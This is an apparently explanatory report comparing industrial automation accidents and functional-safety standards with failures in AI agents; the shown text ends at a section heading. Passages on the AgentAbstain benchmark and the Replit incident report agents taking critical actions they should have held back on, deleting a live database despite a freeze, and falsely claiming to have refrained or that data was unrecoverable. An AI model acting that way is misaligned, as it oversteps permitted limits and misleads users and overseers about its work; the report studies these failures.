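# Industrial automation accidents and unanticipated failures in AI agents

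## Control systems, safety systems and the meaning of an unanticipated failure

Industrial automation uses sensors, controllers and powered devices to run machines and processes with little human intervention. Engineers list the conditions they expect the equipment to encounter, including many in which some part has broken, and design a response to each. In some recorded accidents, the equipment entered a condition that was not on the list, or the listed response was wrong. The same can happen to an AI agent, a system in which a learned model repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools or a robot's body.

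Functional safety is the discipline that deals with such cases. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the field's main standard, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2004). One example is a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before its windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to an input.

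### From sensor to valve

When a storage tank is filling with petrol from a pipeline, a level gauge (the sensor) measures the height of the liquid and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a set level and, when the petrol reaches it, sends a command to close a motorised valve on the inlet pipe. The valve is the actuator, the part that changes something in the physical world. Once it closes, the level stops rising, the gauge registers that, and the loop starts again.

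Each link in this chain acts only on what the previous link supplies. If the gauge sticks at ten metres, the controller holds the valve open, as programmed, and petrol overflows the tank. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lets a plant claim a failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours for a control system outside the safety-related class. That is about one failure every eleven years for one tank. At that rate, a depot with fifty tanks would have a control failure about every twelve weeks.

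Plants with serious hazards therefore add a second chain. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* describes a safety instrumented system as detectors, a logic unit and actuating items, such as valves or brakes, that bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. For the tank, the safe state is a closed inlet, which a float switch near the rim could trigger through its own logic unit and shutoff valve. Engineers call this a trip because it acts after a reading has passed a safe limit. An interlock prevents the hazardous action from starting, for instance by blocking any command to open the inlet of a full tank. HSE asks for enough independence between protection and control that one fault does not disable both. It lists things the two might share, including sensors, power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff.

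The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident analysis of industrial automation* describes a petrol spill at a French refinery on 18 January 2009. A tank had been filling since 2:30 in the morning at about 630 cubic metres an hour. At 2:23 in the afternoon, its floating roof touched a mechanical high-level alarm, while the gauge showed 10.04 metres against a high mark of 14.6. The gauge was four metres out, and staff had known about the fault for eight days without correcting it. The alarm did not depend on the gauge and worked correctly, but it only alerted the control room and did not close a valve. The procedure required staff to stop the pump, but they kept filling the tank, and about ten cubic metres of petrol ended up in the retention basin. The IEC counts any critical action of a human operator as part of the safety system, so by its definition the operators' response was the part of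 the system that failed.

### The standards

Four standards come up often in this field. IEC 61508 covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry, and grades their safety functions in four safety integrity levels. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry, so it covers the tank. ISO 13849-1 (current edition: ISO, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems*, 2023) covers the parts of a machine's controls that perform safety functions, such as the circuit that stops a blade when someone lifts the cover, and grades them in five performance levels. ISO 10218 (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025) covers industrial robots, with part 1 on the robot itself and part 2 on the robot installed in a working cell.

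IEC 61508, last published in 2010, is under revision. Voting on part 2 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for the IEC draft. The new part 1 clarifies how the scope relates to artificial intelligence, and the draft of part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for AI as a class of software technology.

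### How engineers classify failures

A failure is always a failure to meet a requirement. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds and has failed if it takes 16. The paper also distinguishes the failure, which is an event, from the fault, which is the state that follows and may last for months.

IEC 61508 sorts failures first by cause. A random hardware failure comes from wear or some other physical degradation, as when the tank gauge's float arm corrodes and jams. Nobody can predict when a particular gauge will fail, but data from many gauges give a failure rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake in specification, design, software, installation or procedure. Suppose an engineer typed the height of a taller neighbouring tank into the controller. The tank will overflow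 every time someone fills it to the set level until the entry is corrected, and replacing the gauge won't help. The mistake can have no effect for years if nobody fills the tank that far. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore warn that a system found free of systematic faults under some conditions may still have them under others. Their examples from practice include a gas detector with its cover left on after commissioning and a valve mounted the wrong way round.

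The standard then sorts by effect and by visibility. A dangerous failure stops a safety function from working when the plant needs it, or makes that more likely. A safe failure triggers the function needlessly, or makes that more likely, and costs production only. Detected means that the failure is evident to staff as soon as it occurs, usually through a diagnostic alarm. The combinations look like this on the tank's safety system:

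| Class | Instance on the tank | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous undetected | The shutoff valve has seized in the open position and gives no sign of it | The tank has no protection, and staff believe it has |
| Dangerous detected | The cable to the high-level switch breaks and the logic unit raises an alarm | The tank has no protection until repair, but staff know |
| Safe undetected | The shutoff valve closes in mid-fill for no reason | Filling stops |
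| Safe detected | The high-level switch reports a minor fault in its own electronics | The trip still works, and staff schedule a repair |

"Safe undetected" means that no diagnostic detected the fault before the valve moved, even though the loss of petrol flow was then obvious. Safety engineers worry more about dangerous undetected failures, which come to light only in a deliberate test or in an emergency. Valves are prone to these failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that valves usually have few self-diagnostic features compared with sensors and logic units, and they class both "fail to close" and "leakage in closed position" as dangerous undetected failures. To find these hidden faults, staff carry out proof tests, in which they exercise the safety function at intervals.

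### Failures outside the list

Designers anticipate that a valve may seize, even though the fault is hidden when it happens. They list the failure mode and schedule the test that finds it. An unanticipated failure state is a condition after a fault for which the design has no response or the wrong one. Such states are hard to rule out. In simple equipment, such as a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor, engineers can define every component's failure modes and work out completely how the system behaves under fault. Most programmable systems are too complex for this. The IEC concedes that engineers cannot, in practice, work out all the ways such a system might fail, and that no test programme can cover everything it might do.

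Three different situations fall under the definition, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a component enters a condition that nobody listed. For example, the tank's designers might provide for a dead gauge and for one stuck at full scale, but not for one that restarts after a dip in the power supply and keeps transmitting the last level in its memory. That reading would look normal but no longer reflect the petrol level, and the controller would have no programmed response to this condition. More thorough analysis or a wider range of fault tests might have revealed it.

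In other cases the designers anticipated the condition but chose the wrong response. The French refinery's system checked for a gauge reading that stayed constant while a tank was filling, and this happened when the reading settled at 11.135 metres. The system responded by sending the control room an error message at 4:45 in the afternoon, more than two hours after the high-level alarm. The technician who went to look found petrol already in the basin. It is debatable whether the message was a wrong response or only a weak one, but it did not limit the spill, whereas closing the inlet would have. Here the designers need to choose a different response rather than improve the detection.

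The hardest case is when every component meets its specification but the specification is wrong. *What Went Wrong?*, in its chapter *Control*, describes a site that relied on a water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm to warn staff to bring in another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line kept its pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of supply.

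The tank can fail in this way too. Many gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom, which equals density × gravity × height. Suppose the engineers set up the safety system's gauge for diesel, at about 840 kilograms per cubic metre, with a trip at 14.6 metres, and the site later switches the tank to petrol, at about 740. The petrol must reach 14.6 × 840/740, or roughly 16.6 metres, to produce enough pressure to trigger the trip. A 16-metre tank would overflow first. Self-diagnosis would find no fault because no part has failed, and a second gauge of the same type would give the same reading.

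This division differs from the one between random and systematic failures. A random failure may well put a plant into an unlisted condition, but wrong responses and wrong specifications are always systematic, because somebody wrote them down. Hardware failure rates do not include them.

### The AI agent as a control loop

An AI agent has the same chain, except that the middle link is a learned model instead of a program that an engineer wrote rule by rule. The model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. In the software agents discussed here, it is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

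A software agent that rebooks a flight reads the traveller's request, calls a tool that searches for seats, reads the result, and calls another tool that cancels or buys. It keeps calling tools and reading the results until it stops. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' ability to hold back, sorts such tools into "lookup" tools that only read, "verify" tools that check a condition, and "commit" tools that change something. Lookup tools serve as the agent's sensors and commit tools as its actuators.

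Unlisted conditions arise in AI agents much as they did on the tank. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tool calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error, a timeout or an out-of-date reading. An agent that handles only success and failure will then try again and may pay the same bill twice. The paper adds a small program around the model that checks whether the intended result already holds before allowing a retry. This improved reliability without changing the model.

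A robot's sensors and actuators are physical. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, describes an ordinary industrial robot as a jointed arm with a controller that receives sensor signals and sends back commands. Its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. Most such robots run a fixed program and are not AI agents. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with learned control, reserve the term "embodied AI" for machines that continuously couple learned perception, reasoning or planning, physical action and feedback from the environment. They add that physical dynamics can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. For example, a moving arm travels some distance after the command to stop.

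### When no rule applies

The most important difference appears in situations the designers did not foresee. A conventional controller with no rule for such a situation does nothing, or does something fixed, such as holding a valve where it is.

An automated system can contribute to an accident by failing to act. On 11 June 2003, a technician at a French pharmaceutical plant, following a badly written procedure, used steam on a mixture that was supposed to stay between 15 and 20 °C. The reactor was not specific to this reaction. Its temperature threshold was 150 °C, and its sensors had no alarms. The mixture reached 56 °C within ten minutes. Soon afterwards, at 70 °C, the safety disc burst and 400 litres escaped. The temperature had reached 84 °C when a foreman noticed it and started the emergency shutdown. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, the plant's risk studies had concentrated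 on the handling of one ingredient and neglected deviations in the reaction. Still, anyone who had checked the threshold beforehand could have predicted that the automation would not respond at 84 °C.

A learned model computes an output for any input, familiar or not. In an agent, that output is nearly always a next step. The agent can stop, but the model has to select stopping as its output.

Liu and colleagues measured how often AI agents correctly choose between acting and holding back. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, which made it right to go ahead in one and right to refuse or ask in the other. Across 17 models available by May 2026, agents were correct on average in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and in 59.1% of those where they should hold back. In 19.7% of all hold-back runs, the agent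 went ahead with the critical action, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refrained. In 17.8%, it did not take the action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Seven models cancelled a flight before they flagged that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool result and the agent carried on. Missing information explains only a minority of these failures.

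Learned agents can stop, and often do. An action they improvise may also be a good one that no fixed rule would have supplied. But a designer can read the tank controller's program to find out what it will do with a frozen reading, whereas with an agent the designer has to run the model and count how often it holds back. The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly in 79.0% of the tasks that called for it, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43.6%.

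## What the accident records contain and where the failures began

Because Liu and colleagues set up every run themselves, they could count how often agents wrongly went ahead. Investigators of industrial accidents start instead from a spill, a fire or an injured worker and reason back to a cause, and other people later gather their summaries into collections. These collections are a good guide to how failures happen but a much poorer guide to how often, because every percentage in them depends on which accidents were included.

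### Three French studies

ARIA is a French government database of industrial accidents, run by BARPI. BARPI's analysts have studied automation in three parts, one for each stage from sensor to valve.

For the part on sensors, the French Ministry of Ecology started with 20,329 accidents that occurred up to the end of 2011 at classified facilities, which are sites that French law treats as a risk to the environment. Analysts searched for words related to sensors, read the matching summaries, and kept an accident if a sensor had triggered it or made it worse. They also kept accidents where a sensor was missing if the accident analysis mentioned the gap and the site planned to fill it. That left 640 cases (3.1%), which they narrowed to 345 in four heavily automated sectors: chemicals and pharmaceuticals, food processing, refining and metallurgy.

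The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation, Part 2/3* applies the same method to what it calls the processing function, which includes controllers, wiring, software, screens and control-room staff. It found 325 accidents up to the end of 2012. The processing function failed in 275 of them and was missing or incomplete in the other 50.

BARPI's *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels, partie 3/3* (2020) covers 326 accidents involving actuators from 1992 to 2018, 28 of them outside France. Valves make up 36% of the equipment involved and pumps 12%. BARPI included actuators that staff had disabled on purpose. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, liquefied gas from a crushed pipe caught fire among the storage spheres of a refinery. Seismometers triggered an automatic shut-off, but it had no effect on that part of the network because staff had fixed the valve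 open after earlier trouble with its pneumatic control. They were supposed to close it by hand in an emergency, but a large pool of gas made that impossible.

| | Sensors | Processing | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 345 (out of 640) | 325 | 326 |
| Equipment failed | 195 | 275 | No split given |
| Equipment missing | 150 | 50 | No split given |
| Faults in specification and design | Up to 31% of accidents with a failed sensor | 45% of root causes | 43% of accidents |
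| Faults in operation and upkeep | 60% to 90% of causes, depending on sector | 46% of root causes | Checks and maintenance 45% of accidents; procedures and training 45% |

The three totals cannot be added together, because some accidents appear in more than one part. Two studies classify one of these accidents differently because they focus on different kinds of failure. On 10 January 2007, a storage tank at a French chemical site was filling with zirconium tetrachloride, which gives off hydrogen chloride in moist air. The pressure alarm tripped repeatedly, but staff trusted the tank's scale, which showed 132 tonnes against a capacity of 150. Material kept arriving for an hour after the vent pipe had burst. The sensor study classifies the accident as measurement drift and notes that the scale had last been checked six years earlier. The processing study attributes it to overconfident operators.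 Both also mention that two machines fed the tank and that the pressure trip could stop only one of them, because of an earlier modification to the plant. They give different figures for the size of the spill, 5,000 to 8,000 kilograms in one and 800 in the other.

### Accidents blamed on a missing sensor

According to the ministry, a suitable sensor would have prevented 150 (43%) of the 345 sensor accidents or made them less severe. One happened at an electric steel mill on 8 June 2007. Staff had switched the cooling of a 70-tonne furnace to a backup circuit without opening its water valve. A tube burned through, water ran onto the molten metal, and the explosion injured two people and cost about €2.3 million. The cooling system had no temperature or pressure sensors that could have revealed the loss of flow. Afterwards the company fitted instruments to the backup circuit and installed a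 hydrogen detector.

The example is convincing, but the 43% depends on what people decided to do after the accidents. If a mill had retrained its staff instead of buying a sensor, its accident would not have entered the sample under this heading, even if a sensor would have helped just as much. Another site might install a sensor mainly because an inspector expects a visible response. The true share could therefore be higher or lower. Nobody tested whether the added sensors would have worked on the day of the accident, and in the other 57% of cases the plant had a sensor that failed.

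### Design faults and poor upkeep

The three studies appear to disagree about where failures begin. When a sensor was present and failed, the analysts blamed a wrong choice, setting or position in at most 31% of cases, and mostly dirt, jamming, bad connections and drift in the rest. In the processing study, specification and design account for almost as many root causes as operation does, and programming alone accounts for 20%. The ministry attributes the difference to dirt and corrosion, which affect electronics in a cabinet less than a probe in a tank and so leave design faults with a larger share.

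That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from how the accidents were classified. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, 45% of the sensor accidents involved a missing sensor and 55% a failed one, and the 31% applies only to the failed sensors. It seems fair to count a missing sensor as a specification fault, since somebody decided what the plant would measure. Specification and design would then account for 45% plus 31% of 55%, or about 62%, of the sensor accidents, a larger share than for the processing accidents.

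The processing study's percentages are shares of the 314 root causes it counts in 275 accidents, so they add up to 100%. BARPI's actuator percentages are shares of accidents, and they can add up to more than 100% because one accident can appear under design, maintenance and training at once.

The cause an analyst finds also depends on how far back they trace the accident. Of the 287 actuator accidents whose first cause BARPI knew or suspected, 67% began with equipment faults, 20% with outside events such as frost or a power cut, and 13% with human actions. On 22 December 2012, for example, an oil fire broke out on a gas compressor at a petrochemical site. A wrench, probably forgotten during the five-yearly overhaul, had worked its way down through the machine and hit its wheels. The vibration tripped the compressor, as designed, but a fouled check valve and a motorised valve that had not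 closed fully failed to isolate it, and gas got into the oil. These look like equipment failures at first, but one step further back the cause is largely maintenance. BARPI argues for taking that step because replacing the broken part leaves its cause in place. Similarly, the ministry traced 173 of the 275 processing failures to mistakes in human supervision, and then traced many of those mistakes to screens, alarms and training.

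### Start-ups, shutdowns and repairs

More than half of the processing accidents happened outside normal operation, when a plant was starting, stopping or under maintenance. For sensors, the ministry measured the same tendency with an influence factor:

influence factor = share of sensor accidents ÷ (share of all accidents + share of sensor accidents)

A value of 0.5 means that a circumstance is equally common in both groups. The factor exceeded 0.75 for shutdown and restart in all four sectors, so these phases made up at least three times as large a share of sensor accidents as of accidents in general. It exceeded 0.92 for failed sensors at idle refineries, a ratio of more than eleven to one. Refining contributed only about thirty accidents, so a few cases could shift that figure considerably.

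The ministry's explanation is that people specify and adjust sensors for steady running. On 13 August 2009, a chemical plant restarted a workshop that used an ammonia circuit to liquefy carbon dioxide. Maintenance staff had removed a pressure transmitter the day before and were still repairing it. The plant relied on that transmitter both to hold the circuit at 13 bar and to shut it down at 14, so the circuit had neither regulation nor protection. The pressure rose until the safety valve opened and released 200 kilograms of ammonia, and the plant evacuated 300 people.

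In April 2013, fire broke out in the boiler house of a pharmaceutical plant that burned off solvent vapour. A protective function diverted the vapour if the mixture came too close to its explosive limit. Nobody had removed this function, but the programmers had made it active only in incineration mode, so it was inactive while the installation was restarting after maintenance.

A restart is a foreseeable event. Both plants had protection against the hazard in one operating mode, but it lapsed in another, and nobody had provided for the gap. In functional safety, these are systematic failures.

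The studies cannot show how much more dangerous these phases are per hour, because ARIA does not record how many hours plants spend in them. Suppose half of a plant's accidents happened while it was starting, stopping or under repair. If it spent a tenth of its time that way, those hours would be nine times as risky as the others. If it spent a third of its time that way, they would be only twice as risky.

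### Thirty-four British incidents

Britain's Health and Safety Executive approached the matter from another side and asked at what stage of a control system's life the main fault had entered. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) gives the result for 34 incidents. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, and HSE left it unchanged. With so few incidents, the percentages convert easily into counts:

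| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a summary of the booklet, reports that about three-fifths of failures were built in before operation. Specification and design together account for 59%, and adding installation brings the total to 65%.

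This is close to the 62% for sensors in French chemical plants if missing sensors are counted as specification faults, but the data are too limited for this agreement to mean much. HSE assigned one primary cause to each of the 34 incidents, so reclassifying a single incident changes a share by about three percentage points. Even if the 34 had been a random sample of control-system failures, the true share for specification could lie anywhere between about 29% and 61%, and HSE instead chose cases that would teach something.

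The French sensor study misquotes these results. It attributes 44% of sensor malfunctions to specification errors and another 15% to installation. HSE's incidents involved control systems as a whole, and HSE attributed 15% of them to design and implementation and 6% to installation.

Changes after commissioning deserve more attention than their second place suggests, because they can undo a sound design. On 3 July 2009, a French chemical plant released 2.5 kilograms of ammonia after moving to a new control system. The old system had stored the recommended flow of salt water for a gas scrubber, but nobody had copied the value to the new one. The scrubber therefore started at minimum flow, which was too little for the day's production. The modified tank feed in the zirconium accident was also a change made after commissioning.

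### Could anyone have seen it coming?

HSE concludes that most of the incidents it examined came from defects that a systematic, risk-based approach would have anticipated, and that few came from subtle ways of failing. In describing the booklet, HSE refers to "obvious defects". If this is right, unanticipated failure states are mostly a sign that systematic analysis was skipped, and the remedy is to carry it out.

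Accident investigations are open to hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s showed that people who learn an outcome overrate how predictable it was. An investigator who knows that a tank overflowed will think the need for the missing alarm was obvious. A fair test of whether a failure was foreseeable needs evidence from before the accident, which exists for some cases.

On 2 May 2012, dimethyl ether leaked from a hose during a delivery to a French cosmetics plant. The gas detectors quickly saturated and sent an off-scale signal, which should have started the safety procedure. Because of a defect in its electronic cards, the central unit treated the signal as a sensor fault and did nothing. The manufacturer had identified this risk in 2008 and had a remedy, new cards and updated software, but the plant was still using cards from 2001. The failure was therefore foreseeable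 without hindsight, as was the one at the French refinery, where staff already knew the tank gauge was faulty.

Other cases are evidence against HSE's claim. BARPI lists three accidents in which the operating company had not considered the scenario in its hazard study, and one that the manufacturer had not considered. Somebody had done a systematic analysis, and it missed the event. HSE could reply that the analysis was not systematic enough, but if every missed defect proves that, no accident could ever count against the claim.

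The sociologist Charles Perrow took nearly the opposite view. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. These systems are both interactively complex, so independent failures combine in unpredictable ways, and tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads quickly. In a loosely coupled system, the same small failures would do little damage.

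An accident at a French chemical plant on 19 February 2002 could support either side. A flow meter gave a wrong value for the nitric acid entering a reactor. Because of a programming error, bypassing the low-level alarm had also bypassed the high-level alarm. A valve opened that should have stayed closed, and over 20 minutes the control-room operator missed three or four alarms. The reactor overheated, an automatic shutdown drained it into an emergency vessel, and a reddish cloud of nitrogen oxides drifted over the site. Each fault was ordinary, and a simple test would have exposed the linked alarms. Probably nobody had foreseen the combination, but HSE's advice holds up reasonably well because engineers did not need to predict it in order to prevent it. Correcting the alarm program might have been enough. Perrow could answer that a large plant contains hundreds of small faults like this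 one, and that nobody knows beforehand which of them will combine.

The records support the claim that many serious failures began with a defect that somebody knew about or that a routine check would have found, but not the claim that most did. The French analysts kept only accidents with enough information to understand them, and BARPI says it knows the first cause in 88% of its actuator cases because it selected the cases for their relevance. This kind of selection tends to exclude accidents that investigators could not explain, which are the ones most likely to fit Perrow's description.

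### Robot deaths and injuries

ARIA leaves out workplace accidents, which go into a separate French database, so it has little on people injured by machines at work. The best figures for robots are American. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, had to search the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", because the census has no code specific to robots. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years.

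An earlier search of the same census, also by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, twenty more than Layne's in two fewer years. Layne's count is probably lower because Layne read every narrative and dropped the cases in which no robot had played a part. In some of those, the word "robot" appeared only in a description of the dead worker's usual duties. The two searches may also have defined robots differently, since there is no agreed definition. The lower count does not mean that robots became safer.

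Thirty-four of the 41 deaths involved a stationary robot, and in 32 the robot struck or caught the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the job in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. So the worker was often there because the robot had stopped working properly.

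Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from the first half of the period and 73% of those from the second. At least part of this increase probably reflects fuller descriptions rather than more dangerous repair work. The census allowed much longer narratives from 2011 on, and mentions of the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers mostly minor injuries. A search of the state insurer's claims found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not", discussed the doubtful ones, and kept 1,076. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Contact with an object or equipment made up 58% of the claims. Another 21% were strains, including back pain from lifting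 parts or loading a machine, which have little to do with the robot's controls.

The researchers classify about three-quarters of the claims as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications in a shared workspace. This figure is uncertain because they relied on narratives of one to three sentences, and their examples of collaborative applications (assembly, material handling, inspection and welding) are also tasks that conventional robots do.

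A study by Sanders and colleagues, summarised by Suresh and colleagues, found 77 robot accidents that caused severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. It used the reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker loses an eye or a body part or is admitted to hospital. These reports cover only workplaces under OSHA's direct authority, so they leave out Michigan, which has its own agency. Michigan and Ohio had the most robot-related deaths in Layne's count.

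All three sources record what the robot did to the worker but seldom whether a sensor, controller or brake had failed first, which limits their use for studying failed automation. The fatal cases that Layne describes in more detail suggest that often none of these had failed. In one, a worker accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck them. In another, an automatic forklift started up again while someone was pulling out a piece of debris. The machines appear to have followed their programs with a person in the way. BARPI has a similar, non-fatal case from a French circuit-board factory in 2014. Two workers were inspecting the nozzles of an etching bath when the pumps started and sprayed them with ammonia solution. The machine was in standby, a mode in which its controller regularly restarted the pumps to mix the bath.

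### No operating hours

Failure rates can't be calculated from these accident collections because none of them records the total hours, machines or demands to divide the failures by. OREDA, a reliability database run by oil companies, comes closer because it tracks equipment whether or not anything goes wrong. In its data for ten oil groups between 1981 and 2009, sensors accounted for 42% of failures in automated control and safety systems, actuators for 50%, and the logic between them for 8%. But these are equipment failures, and most of them harmed nobody.

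Trends in accident counts are hard to interpret without hours of exposure. In the four French sectors, the yearly number of sensor accidents doubled between 1992–1999 and 2000–2008, and processing accidents tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The ministry points to the spread of automation, but better reporting would produce the same increase. In Ohio, robot claims fell by 51% over twenty years in which robots became far more common. This may reflect better safety, but the researchers had no count of robots or of hours spent near them, and employers with enough money can insure themselves and leave the state scheme.

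Reporting is also uneven. French inspectors watch high-hazard sites closely, and BARPI has better contacts in some industries than in others, so a small leak at a refinery is more likely to reach the database than the same leak at a bakery. Nuclear plants have their own database. Car manufacturing and packaging are highly automated and use many robots, but they barely appear in ARIA. The French figures therefore mainly cover the chemical, fuel, food and metal industries, and there is no good reason to expect the same proportions on an assembly line.

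### What AI incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, is the closest equivalent for AI. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a press report, and editors group the reports by incident. Each entry gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, and who was harmed. The OECD has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both cover every kind of AI, including deepfakes, biased scoring systems and driverless cars, so their totals are not counts of agent failures. The AI Incident Database even includes the 2015 death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, which involved a conventional industrial robot.

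One well-known entry concerns a coding agent from the company Replit, which the investor Jason Lemkin was using to build an application in July 2025. The agent deleted the live database although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, then wrongly said that a rollback could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones. By ARIA's criteria, this would count as an accident with a missing safeguard because the company planned to install one afterwards. The 43% figure is uncertain for the same reason.

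Public accounts of agent failures are vivid and include some of the agent's own messages, which have no equivalent when a valve fails, but they leave out much else. French accident summaries often include which alarm tripped, the minute it tripped, and which devices were out of service. The equivalent for an agent would be the model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and a complete log of its calls and their results. Companies have this information but seldom publish it, so people who classify entries for the AI Incident Database have to mark many technical causes as only possible.

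The threshold for inclusion also differs. ARIA includes a release of 2.5 kilograms of ammonia that bothered none of the staff but was reported by someone outside the plant. When an AI agent pays a bill twice, the error leads to a complaint and a refund, and no journalist hears of it. AI databases therefore over-represent large or strange failures relative to common ones, and they omit faults that nobody notices.

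This makes some promising parallels impossible to check. If agents resembled chemical plants, their failures would cluster around restarts after an interruption, changes of tools and repairs to a broken environment, but the databases have no field for the phase of work. If HSE's second-largest category also applied to agents, many failures would follow an update. That would be serious for systems whose makers replace the model every few months, but an entry rarely shows what had changed in the weeks before the failure.

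Even the Replit case is hard to place in HSE's scheme. The agent's access to the live database might have been a specification fault, if nobody had required a barrier, or a design fault, if a barrier was required but the one built was weak. A recent change to the model or its instructions might also have made the deletion more likely. Choosing between these explanations would take the requirements, the change history and the log. The editors of a public database can ask for these records but cannot demand them, as an HSE inspector could from a factory.

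## Sensor readings and tool results that are wrong but look normal

Some French accident summaries give the exact reading that a faulty sensor was sending, and in several of them the reading looked normal. A quiet fault like this returns a plausible but wrong value and no error signal, whereas a loud fault, such as a dead signal or an error message, shows that something has failed. AI agents get both kinds from their tools. For example, a search can fail loudly by timing out, or quietly by returning half of the matching records as if they were all of them.

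### Three kinds of sensor failure

The French Ministry of Ecology sorts failed sensors into three classes. Some were unsuited to their task because they were the wrong type, in the wrong place or set to the wrong threshold. Some had stopped working because of dirt, frost, corrosion, a bad connection or a bypass. Others worked but gave false information, mostly because their calibration had drifted.

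| Share of accidents with a failed sensor | Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | Food processing | Refining | Metallurgy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuited to its task | 31% | 31% | Few cases | Few cases |
| Not working | 48% | 66% | 80% | 70% |
| Giving false information | Over 20% | No separate figure | Over 20% | No separate figure |

The shares don't add up exactly. In food processing, the first two classes leave only 3% for false information, although the ministry puts that class at 11% to 30% across the four sectors. In refining, the total exceeds 100%. Some accidents may fall into two classes.

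The classes describe causes, so they do not separate faults that produce normal-looking readings from faults that produce obviously wrong ones. A float jammed by dirt belongs under "not working", but the level it transmits can look as normal as the level from a gauge that has drifted.

Wrong readings are also common outside accidents. A French association of instrument users tested 107 devices, mostly sensors, over five years. Of these, 39% failed to meet their specifications under reference conditions, and 74% failed under disturbances such as temperature changes. In a survey of 192 French sites, only 3% calibrated their sensors as often as the supplier recommended. Nearly 7% calibrated them only when a problem arose, which does little to catch faults that cause no visible problem.

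### Range checks and rate checks

The simplest test of a reading is to compare it with physical limits. The level in a 16-metre tank cannot be 20 metres or minus one metre. Many industrial sensors report values as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so zero current means a broken wire rather than an empty tank.

A rate check compares successive readings. Pumping 630 cubic metres an hour into a tank with a floor area of 1,000 square metres raises the level by 63 centimetres an hour. A reading that jumps two metres in a minute, or stays the same while the pump is running, must be wrong.

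Neither check would have caught the faulty gauge at the French refinery in time. Its reading was four metres too low but well inside the normal range, and it rose at the correct rate because the error was constant. The system reacted only when the reading froze, long after the high-level alarm. Calculating the level from the volume pumped in would not have helped either if the calculation had started from the gauge's first reading, which contained the same error.

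When the floating roof touched the mechanical high-level alarm, the alarm indicated that the tank was full, while the gauge showed the level four metres below full. Both signals already reached the control room, so a short program could have compared them and closed the inlet if they disagreed. The spill cost about €100,000 in damage to the roof and €12,000 for cleaning. Staff already knew the gauge was faulty, but the control system kept using its reading as if it were correct.

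A system also has to respond correctly when a reading fails a range check. An off-scale signal from a gas detector can mean that the sensor has broken or that there is more gas than it can measure. At the French cosmetics plant with the outdated electronic cards, a delivery hose leaked because its material was incompatible with dimethyl ether, a flammable gas, and the central unit treated the off-scale signal as a sensor fault. An operator happened to notice the leak and alerted the lorry driver, who closed the valve on the tank.

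The detectors had sensed the gas, and the system had recognised that the signal was out of range, but the signal was misinterpreted. When an off-scale reading could mean either a fault or an extreme hazard, the cautious rule is to assume the hazard until someone has checked, though this causes some needless shutdowns. Saturation also played a part in an accident in June 2007, when a fertiliser plant released 200 kilograms of nitrogen oxides over 50 minutes while restarting. Its analyser was saturated, the alarm setting did not suit a restart, and the operators learned of the release from the reddish smoke.

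### Comparing independent measurements

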